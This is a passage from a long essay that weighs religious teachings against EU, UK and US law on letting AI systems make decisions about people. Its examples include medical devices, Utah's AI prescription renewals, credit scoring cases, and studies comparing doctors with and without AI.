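Paragraph 75, which concerns who receives treatment, fits insurers better than paragraph 74 does. An insurer could argue that paragraph 74 doesn't apply because insurers decide what to pay for, not how to treat anyone. That distinction makes little difference to a patient who can't pay for the care himself. Whether UnitedHealth violated paragraph 75 depends largely on whether nH Predict's output reflected patients' needs or the company's budget.

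### Devices that act without asking

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and gives a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It acts within seconds, even if the patient is asleep or unconscious.

Suppose a cardiologist examines Omar, recommends a defibrillator and chooses the heart rate at which it will treat him. In a trial of 1,500 patients, Arthur Moss and colleagues (2012) found that programming defibrillators to act only at higher heart rates reduced the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about 79%, and the risk of death by about 55%, compared with conventional settings.

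If Omar's defibrillator shocks him next year, it makes sense to call the shock the cardiologist's decision. She judged in advance that he should get one if his heart behaved in a certain way, and the device only checks whether it has. She might leave a night nurse the same sort of instruction.

An automated insulin pump has more latitude. It reads the patient's glucose level every few minutes and adjusts the dose within limits that she and her doctor have set. Nobody chose the exact dose she receives at 3 a.m., but the doctor knows roughly what the pump will do and why it suits her. A rule set in advance seems to count as the doctor's decision if the doctor has assessed this particular patient and can foresee what the machine will do. An instruction to "keep her healthy" would not count, because the machine would have to work out nearly everything itself.

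The defibrillators in airports and shopping centres are harder to reconcile with paragraph 74. No doctor has examined the person who collapses. The device determines whether a shock would help, and a bystander who can't read a heart trace presses the button when prompted. Some models deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button. The best justification is the one Nevins gives for driverless cars, that someone could die during the wait for human approval.

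Taken literally, the Vatican's rule would forbid the automated defibrillators that Catholic hospitals have good reason to keep on their walls. The Vatican probably didn't have these devices in mind. It would be reasonable to read the rule as covering choices about a patient's course of treatment, with an exception for emergencies in which nobody qualified has time to choose.

### Prescriptions in Utah

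Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to request a prescription renewal from Doctronic, an AI service that covers about 190 medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The state waived some of its rules so the company could test the system. By October, Utah's medical AI pilots also included three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

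In April 2026, Utah told its medical board that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) had reported in January that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required". The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases, in which doctors first review each renewal before the system issues it, then review each one soon afterwards, and finally check only a random sample. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, though the company expected to automate the process fully before long.

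The first phase is decision support, as long as the doctors really consider each case. The later phases are delegation, and in the third nobody would look at most of the renewals. The system must pass difficult cases to a doctor, and it may not start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled drugs.

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed by the time he sees them six months later. For example, a blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

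Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. Doctronic's own public figure is 97%. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the company received from January to September, and that in 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public documents don't show whether the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes.

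Better data could answer these objections, but it would not settle who is responsible for a mistake. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for running and monitoring the service, and preserves injured patients' legal remedies. But the same researchers found that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages, require arbitration and disclaim a doctor–patient relationship. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, said courts had not yet worked out who is liable for such errors. She also thought most of the medicines on the list were low risk.

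The doctor's original prescription covers only a limited period, and so does her decision. If she wanted to see the patient again before he took any more of the medicine, an automatic renewal would override her judgment. This weakens one possible defense of the third phase, that a doctor already made the decision when she first prescribed the medicine.

The Vatican also wants AI to bring care to isolated people, and a quick renewal could matter a great deal to someone who lives hours from a clinic. The doctor could respect both aims by writing the conditions for renewal herself. She could authorise a year of blood pressure tablets, provided the patient's readings stayed within a certain range, his kidney tests were normal and he started no other medicines. The AI would then check conditions she had chosen for him, much as Omar's defibrillator does.

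## Religious duties and legal rights against automated decisions

The families suing UnitedHealthcare say they were owed a human decision because the insurer had promised one in its documents. European Union law gives people a similar claim even if the company promised nothing. Like the objection from standing, this claim doesn't depend on showing that the computer was wrong. But the person affected can give it up, which most of the religious arguments don't obviously allow.

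### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers automated decisions in Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations:

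1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
2. EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, legislators choose the safeguards. The preamble says these should include human intervention, but preambles aren't legally binding. A state could therefore try to authorise automatic pension refusals with a safeguard weaker than human intervention.

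Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR forbids the automated decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, stressed how much the answer matters both to those making the decisions and to those subject to them. If people could only object, a bank that met none of the three exceptions could still refuse a thousand applicants automatically and respond only to those who complained. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

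In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the rule. The proposal would have turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups. A bank could have called automation "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that national governments dropped this change from an early compromise text. They agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

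### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it knew about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

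The German court that heard her complaint saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led the lender to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

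This is close to the religious critics' view that signing a refusal isn't the same as judging the case. The court also looked beyond the formal decision-maker to what had determined the result. But "draws strongly" is a rough test, since a careful loan officer may also agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court,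 which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The judgment gives her much of what Leo XIV wants when he writes that someone must be able to justify a decision. But if nobody had reasons for refusing her, it can't give her any person's reasons.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts stricter rules on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or the risk of reoffending. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the Act mentions automation bias as a risk for these overseers to watch for. For most Annex III systems, people adversely affected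 by a decision based on the system's output can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Most of this is not yet in force. An amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The oversight duties have not changed, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter but depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

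The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime.

The Act's oversight requirement is closer to the weaker of Leo's two demands in his October speech. An overseer must be able to intervene but usually doesn't have to judge each case, so a bank could meet this requirement while its software refused loans, if Article 22 allowed it. The Act is stricter about identifying people at a distance, for example by face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. According to the preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision, which is almost exactly what the Iranian and Malaysian scholars concluded about religious courts.

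### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the replacements as Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". For most personal data, an organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law before it automates a significant decision. But it must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restrictions largely survive for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A British lender can therefore routinely let software refuse loans, as long as a person will review a refusal when asked.

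The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal law requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision. The best-known American case on algorithmic judgment is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica examined in Florida, rated him high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

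The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the score was only one factor and that the judge had his own duty to decide the right sentence. It also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must warn judges of its limits.

In *AI in the Courts*, Grossman, Grimm and Coglianese (2024) disagreed about the ruling. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, argued that the judge can't know how much weight the tool's score deserves if the defendant can't test the tool. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, thought the case was correctly decided under existing law, partly because a human judge remained "in the loop". He added that American due process takes accuracy and cost into account, so constitutional values might one day even require courts to use AI.

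Grossman and Grimm have the better argument on this point. Aquinas holds that someone who takes counsel must still judge whether it is good. A judge who receives a score produced by a secret method is badly placed to do so. *Loomis* protects the judge's formal authority over the sentence but does less to ensure that he can exercise it.

### Who can waive the claim

Both law and religion can impose duties on whoever makes a decision about someone else. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out that one person's claim against another always comes with a duty on the other's part. If Article 22 prohibits a bank from refusing people automatically, the bank has a duty not to do so. When comparing legal and religious duties, it is more useful to ask to whom each duty is owed, because that person can usually waive it.

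| | EU (Article 22) | UK since 2025 | *Loomis* | Religious arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the claim? | The person judged | The person judged | The defendant | God, and often the person judged as well |
| Can consent waive it? | Yes, if explicit | Consent matters mainly for sensitive data | Not at issue | Usually not, though Jewish law gives consent some force in money disputes |
| What triggers it? | A solely automated decision with serious effects | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A secret score used in sentencing | Leaving to a machine a judgment that a person owed |
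| What counts as human involvement? | Real influence on the result | "Meaningful" involvement | A judge who treats the score as one factor | A person who judges the case and can answer for it |
| What remedy follows? | Human review, explanation, compensation, fines | Information, human review, a chance to contest | An appeal against the sentence | Putting the harm right, and repentance |

On the Protestant account, an applicant can't excuse a loan officer from answering to God, because she has no right to waive that claim. Islamic law allows someone who deposits silver with a neighbour to let the neighbour pass it to someone else, so consent can matter to some trusts. But an official holds public office in trust from God, and a claimant presumably can't release him from that trust.

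Jewish law comes closest to the consent exception, since two litigants can accept even cattle herders as judges of a money dispute. But both have to agree, and the GDPR likewise requires people to give consent freely. An applicant has little choice if no bank will look at her form until she ticks a consent box.

### A refused loan under law and religion

Suppose Marta, the florist who missed two payments while she was in hospital, applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's program refuses her at once, relying on an agency's score, and an officer will look at the refusal only if she complains.

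Under EU law, this is an automated decision, and after SCHUFA the agency's score may be one too. The bank therefore needs one of the exceptions. If Marta gave valid, explicit consent, the bank can refuse her automatically but must offer human intervention. She can find out how the program used her data, complain to a regulator, and claim compensation for harm if the bank broke the rules. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers further rights to human review, but it doesn't cover Marta because she wants the van for her business.

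If Marta complains, and the officer asks about last spring and approves the loan, most religious critics would have little left to object to. Their disagreement with the law is clearer if she does nothing, perhaps because she is tired of forms or assumes the computer must be right. The bank has then broken no rule, since it offered a review and she didn't ask for one. But if a person owed her a judgment, she still hasn't received it. Catholic teaching doesn't clearly require banks to provide a human judgment, because the Vatican only urges caution about delegating economic decisions. That duty follows from the stricter arguments about answerability and trust.

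Suppose Marta complains, and an officer reads her file carefully, understands about the hospital, and still refuses her because he is behind on his targets. Article 22 gives her little further help, because a person has made the decision. Leo would still object, since he wants compassion as well as a human decision-maker. The law can require the bank to provide a reviewer, but it would be hard to write an enforceable rule requiring him to be merciful.

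Article 22 can even keep Marta's stay in hospital, the fact most likely to win her sympathy, out of the program's decision. The stay is health data, and the article generally bars automated decisions based on such data without her explicit consent. This protects sick people from programs that would penalise them. But without this data, a program can't make allowances for the reason she missed the payments, whereas she can tell the officer about it.

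The law and the religious arguments also hold different people responsible. The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", here the bank, which can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a serious breach. The manager who chose the system may lose nothing. Religious writers would want her to recognise that she wronged Marta, regret it and put it right, which the bank can't do for her by paying a fine.

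The legal right has a large advantage for Marta, however, because she can use it even against a manager with no conscience. A duty owed to God may go deeper, but no regulator will enforce it if the manager ignores it.

### Religious influence on the laws

Direct religious influence on these laws is hard to show. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and the AI Act in 2024, before the main Catholic texts, *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared. Churches did have access to legislators. An EU treaty requires regular dialogue with churches, and the Catholic bishops' commission to the EU responded to the consultation that preceded the AI Act. But a submission is weak evidence of influence unless a passage in the law can be traced to it.

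The known origins of Article 22 are mostly secular. A French law of 1978 forbade courts to use an automated profile of a person as the basis for any decision that involved assessing human behaviour. Parliament passed it after *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link official files on citizens. In 1992 the European Commission, explaining a forerunner of Article 22, warned that a computer's result looks so objective that a decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibilities. The Commission was therefore worried about the decision-maker as well as the person affected by the decision. Leo made a similar point about apparent neutrality in 2026.

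Religion may have influenced Article 22 of the GDPR indirectly, through the idea of dignity. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the German lawyer Thomas Helbing connects the article closely with human dignity and says it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". German constitutional lawyers took this language largely from Günter Dürig, a Catholic jurist of the 1950s who drew on Kant. The historian Samuel Moyn argues in *Christian Human Rights* (2015) that Christian thinkers, many of them Catholic, did much to bring dignity into European politics in the 1930s and 1940s. If he is right, Vatican teaching and the GDPR draw partly on the same tradition, though that doesn't make Article 22 a religious rule.

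David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, thinks that Leo's encyclical "closely echoes established principles of international law". His Council on Foreign Relations article, *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, compares the encyclical with the UN Charter, the laws of war and the UN's principles on business and human rights.

His description also fits much of what Leo writes about automated decisions. EU law already provided for appeals, explanations and identifiable responsibility, and Leo calls for "robust legal frameworks". But he goes beyond existing law by treating mercy and forgiveness as political actions and by forbidding entrusting lethal decisions to machines. That prohibition can hardly be settled law, since the countries that met in Geneva in November could not agree even to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

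### Whether a secular state may adopt the rule

Suppose a parliament considers a law barring officials from refusing a benefit unless a person has judged the claim. Some members support it because they believe God will ask officials to account for their judgments. The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens may bring religious arguments into politics, as long as in due course they also offer reasons that people of other beliefs could reasonably accept. Critics such as Nicholas Wolterstorff reply that this condition is unfair to believers, whose deepest reasons may be religious.

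Courts often don't require such a strict separation. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws. These laws had begun as a way to enforce the Christian Sabbath, but the Court reasoned that they had come to serve the secular purpose of providing a common day of rest. By that reasoning, a rule against delegation could stand even if many of its supporters were religious, as long as it also served a secular purpose.

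A person who loses her income has an interest in being heard by someone who can respond to what she says, and citizens of any belief can want officials to answer for how they use public power. The term "dignity" usefully describes part of this, but it is vague, and some claimants would find a form more respectful than a prejudiced official. Dignity is therefore a better argument for guaranteeing a hearing than for banning every automatic refusal.

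A law that depended only on religious authority would be harder to defend, to believers as well as atheists. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's resolution contains no general rule against delegation, and the rabbis disagree among themselves, so the state would be choosing between religious views. Leo also gives Catholics a reason to argue in terms that others can share, because he wants open debate about the ethical frameworks built into AI and objects to letting a small group decide what counts as moral for these systems. The same should apply to a moral rule about who may use AI.

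A state can also protect the person who makes the decisions without adopting her theology. If a Presbyterian benefits officer refuses on grounds of conscience to approve decisions she has not considered, freedom of religion may give her some protection. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, the US Supreme Court held that an employer must accommodate an employee's religious practice unless the burden on its business would be substantial. The officer's agency would have to show such a burden, and might well be able to if it needs 200 signatures a day from her.

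Shared reasons for requiring a human decision are weakest when a well-informed adult prefers the machine. If Marta wants an answer in ten seconds and accepts the risk, it isn't obvious why the state should insist on an officer. The best reason may be the effect on other borrowers. If nearly everyone accepts automatic decisions, banks will stop employing people who can judge a loan, and someone with an unusual history will have nobody to ask. Sunday closing laws had a similar rationale, since a common day of rest is hard to keep if each shop may open whenever its staff agree. But a rule that nobody could waive would make loans slower and more expensive, including for borrowers as short of money as Marta.

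## Whether the objections hold if machines judge better

A patient might prefer a machine because it is more likely to be right, and a religious critic can't dismiss that reason as easily as a borrower's wish for an answer in ten seconds. The objection that machines lack the standing to judge applies however well they judge, so anyone who holds it must be ready to defend human decisions that leave some people worse off than a machine's would.

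### The argument from better outcomes

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla. (Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invests in AI.) They argue that at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. In a line that Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes, they predict that "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". Their reasoning applies well beyond medicine:

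1. People who decide for others owe them the best decision available.
2. In some fields, a machine decides better than a person.
3. Giving a person the final say makes the machine's decisions worse.
4. Therefore, in those fields, insisting on a human final say wrongs the people affected.

One could object that the first premise is too strong, since nobody thinks every patient has a right to the world's best surgeon. But a surgeon can operate on only one person at a time, whereas a hospital can run good software for everyone and so has less excuse for withholding it. A better objection is that people may be owed something besides a correct result, such as a hearing.

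The American Medical Association, the main professional body for American doctors, insists that humans must stay in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Such a patient might well want whichever was less likely to miss a heart attack, the doctor or the model.

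### Machines against doctors

In October 2026 *Science* published a test of a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors, including one whose job is to challenge the others. The system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, against about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. These doctors were general physicians (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), and specialists would presumably do better on cases in their own field.

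The machines' advantage extends beyond medical puzzles to primary care. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of 150 primary-care cases, 20.7% of the physicians' answers were rated poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% to 14% for the five AI systems. All five also scored higher than the physicians on initial treatment, although the weakest did so only narrowly.

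Most of this research uses written cases, which someone has already tidied up. One exception is a study of 76 real emergency patients, in which OpenAI's o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors. Adam Rodman, one of its authors, told Narang (2026) that the result held up on real clinical data but did not show that using the model would improve care. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of clinical studies in which language models won only 33% of head-to-head comparisons with people, and won less often as the tasks became more realistic. Many of those studies presumably tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

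On the whole, the second premise looks true for diagnosis from a written record, and increasingly plausible for choosing treatment.

### When a person has the final say

The third premise is more surprising, because one would expect a doctor with a good adviser to do at least as well as the adviser. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, collects results from several trials. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two trials of doctors using GPT-4, and Daniel McDuff and colleagues ran one with an older Google model. All three trials are old by the standards of the technology, but the kidney-disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, which used GPT-5, shows the same pattern.

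| Trial | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, 2025 | Managing a patient's care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Difficult diagnoses, ten guesses allowed | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Bentegeac, 2026 | Kidney disease, three guesses allowed | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, the doctors erred more often by ignoring good advice from the AI than by following bad advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they changed it in only 85 of 178 cases. They abandoned a correct answer because of bad advice once in 69 cases.

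Other doctors made the opposite mistake of deferring to an AI when it was wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought one of its sources supported it, compared with 2 of the 25 where they did not. The figures imply that the AI alone got 168 of 192 questions right, or 87.5%, so these doctors too would have scored higher by always copying it.

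Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of results that also measured AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Their 2024 analysis of mostly older systems had found much the same. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the earlier average included opposite effects, since adding a person helped when the person was the stronger partner and hurt when the machine was.

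There is therefore fairly strong evidence that giving a person the final say tends to lower accuracy once the machine is clearly better. The evidence against human involvement in general is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and machines did better when each handled different parts of a task. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar that AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study at one hospital, medical staff rated explanations about end-of-life care higher when doctors had revised AI drafts than when doctors or AI wrote them alone.

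A human check is also less reliable than people might hope when the machine is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Lahore worked through six cases with an AI's help. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its answers. Half saw suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases, and one faulty suggestion cited a test result that was not in the file. These doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the half who saw only sound advice.

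All these studies score answers against ones already judged correct. They test whether someone can work out what is wrong with a patient or which treatment experts would approve, but that is only part of deciding what to do. For example, whether a frail man should have an operation that might give him another year depends partly on what he wants from that year.

### Bail and moral advice

Bail decisions are closer to the cases that worry religious critics, but researchers have mostly evaluated them as predictions. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several years of New York City arrests. They estimated that following it could have cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct. These estimates come from simulations, and nobody can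 observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Later results are mixed. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which judges saw a risk score in some cases but not others. The score didn't noticeably improve their decisions, and following it automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judges did. The truth of the second premise may depend on which court's algorithm is being considered.

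New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so their decision was mostly a forecast. Forecasting is a much smaller part of deciding whether a prisoner whose mother is dying should finish his sentence at home.

Moral advice can't be checked against an answer key. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from the *New York Times* ethics columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the AI's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This shows that people find the advice convincing, which is some evidence that it is good. It can't show that the advice was right, because flattering advice would also get good ratings.

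### The price of a final say

Suppose a machine makes one decision about each of 10,000 people and gets 200 wrong, and that the number of errors rises to 400 when a person can overrule it. Giving a person the final say then adds 200 wrong decisions, or one for every 50 people.

The total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The person may overrule the machine 300 times, and be right in 50 of those cases and wrong in 250. The 50 people she rescues are better off because she was there. But her decisions improve overall accuracy only if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrules, however many others she leaves alone.

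Whether human judgment is worth the additional errors depends on their consequences. If the decisions are about a discount on electricity bills, and claimants can get mistakes corrected in a few weeks, a society might reasonably accept 200 more mistakes so that a person considers every claim. If the decisions are about which patients have cancer, it would be very hard to justify the additional mistakes to the 200 patients affected.

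An institution can also have people review fewer decisions. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals and that a person reviews only those. If the errors she introduces and the errors she corrects are spread evenly across all the decisions, the extra errors fall from 200 to 20. This arrangement keeps a person where Leo XIV seems most concerned to have one. Some extra errors remain, though, and a critic who holds that people must make these decisions has to accept them.

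### Which arguments depend on performance

Better machines would affect the arguments from the different traditions in different ways:

| Argument | Would a better machine answer it? |
|---|---|
| Software is biased or makes mistakes | Yes |
| A judge must be learned | Yes |
| Society must first consider the poorest | Yes, if they end up better off |
| Nobody can see how the system reached its result | Partly, if the system becomes easier to explain |
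| A good act requires the agent's own judgment | No, but the loss falls on the agent |
| Someone must answer to God for the judgment | No |
| Only a person can show mercy | No |
| A sick person should have the best doctor available | It becomes a reason to use the machine |

The arguments that still hold if machines judge better show that a human decision has some value apart from its accuracy, but not how much. Three imaginary cases help to separate these two questions.

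### A faultless oracle

Suppose a machine could tell a judge with certainty whether Luca, the burglar who has asked for early release, will ever burgle again. Leo would probably reject the example. In paragraph 128 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that a person's future "is not calculable" because it depends on freedom and grace. But most Christians believe that God knows what Luca will freely do, so they can't easily argue that such knowledge would rule out his freedom.

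Even so, an oracle that only predicts would leave the judge with most of the moral questions. If Luca will never offend again, she must still decide whether he has served enough of his sentence, and if he will offend again, she must decide whether a court may hold him for something he hasn't done.

A stronger oracle would take everything into account and give the right decision, so the judge would be wrong whenever she overruled it. She could still make the decision her own by accepting its answer, much as Aquinas thinks people should listen to the wise. But the answer might sometimes be that she should decide for herself, because if the objection from standing is correct, whether a decision is right depends partly on who makes it.

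The Talmud describes a similar case in Bava Metzia 59b. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether a particular oven can become ritually impure, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua responds by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." The rabbis follow the majority, and God is said to have laughed and conceded that his children had defeated him. The heavenly voice could hardly have been mistaken, but being right did not give it authority to settle a question God had left to the rabbis.

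In a well-known hadith, Muhammad tells people who bring him disputes that he is only human and judges by what he hears, so a more eloquent litigant may win something that isn't his. Muslims believe that God could have revealed the truth to him in each case, but Muhammad judged on the evidence, as later judges would have to.

These stories are good support for the idea that authority to judge doesn't simply follow accuracy. They are less helpful against a diagnostic program, because a majority of rabbis can determine how Jewish law treats an oven, but no vote among doctors can change whether a tumour is benign. Scripture also approves of some oracles. In Numbers 27:21, Joshua must lead the people out or back according to the answer a priest receives through the Urim, an object for consulting God. Believers obey such an answer because it comes from God, and a machine could be just as accurate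 without having the same authority over them.

### Two identical verdicts

Suppose a judge and a program each consider Luca's request and refuse it for the same reasons, word for word. Neither refusal is better on performance. Cherlow's view about rabbinic rulings implies that the judge's refusal is still worth more, because he thinks it matters to know that a person wrote it.

If that knowledge were all that mattered, the court could put the judge's name on the program's letter and Luca would be just as well off. Most people would call this a fraud, because he would falsely believe that someone had considered his life and would have to live with the decision. The value seems to depend on what happened, not only on how Luca feels about it.

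The same test also raises a problem for human courts. If the judge signed a letter that her clerk had drafted and she had not read, the text would again be identical, but she would have judged nothing. Critics who care about this difference must also object to what she did.

Keeping the outcome the same makes the difference between the two verdicts easier to see, but it also means Luca loses nothing by preferring the judge. If the judge would wrongly refuse twice as many prisoners as the program, Luca might gladly give up being judged by a person. The example is therefore good evidence that human judgment has some value of its own, but not that this value outweighs a year in prison.

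### Decision by lot

The Bible often approves of casting lots, even though this decides a matter without considering anyone's case. In Numbers 26 the promised land is divided among the tribes by lot, and in Acts 1 the apostles cast lots to choose Matthias to replace Judas. Muhammad drew lots to decide which of his wives would travel with him. If people may settle such things by lot, it can't always be wrong to let something other than human judgment decide what happens to a person.

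One reply is that God controls the result when people cast lots, since Proverbs 16:33 says that people cast the lot but the decision is the Lord's. But God could govern software too, so the same argument would also justify letting software decide. The Qur'an, by contrast, forbids divining with arrows (5:90).

A better reply is that people have used lots to settle what remained after they had judged as far as they could. Before casting lots to replace Judas, the apostles set out what the job required, found two men who qualified, and prayed. Augustine, the fifth-century bishop, imagines someone who has enough to help only one of two people, when neither is needier or closer to him. He thinks the fairest thing is to draw lots. Aquinas allows lots for dividing property when the parties can't agree, but not for choosing church leaders, whom he thinks people should choose with the help of the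 Holy Spirit.

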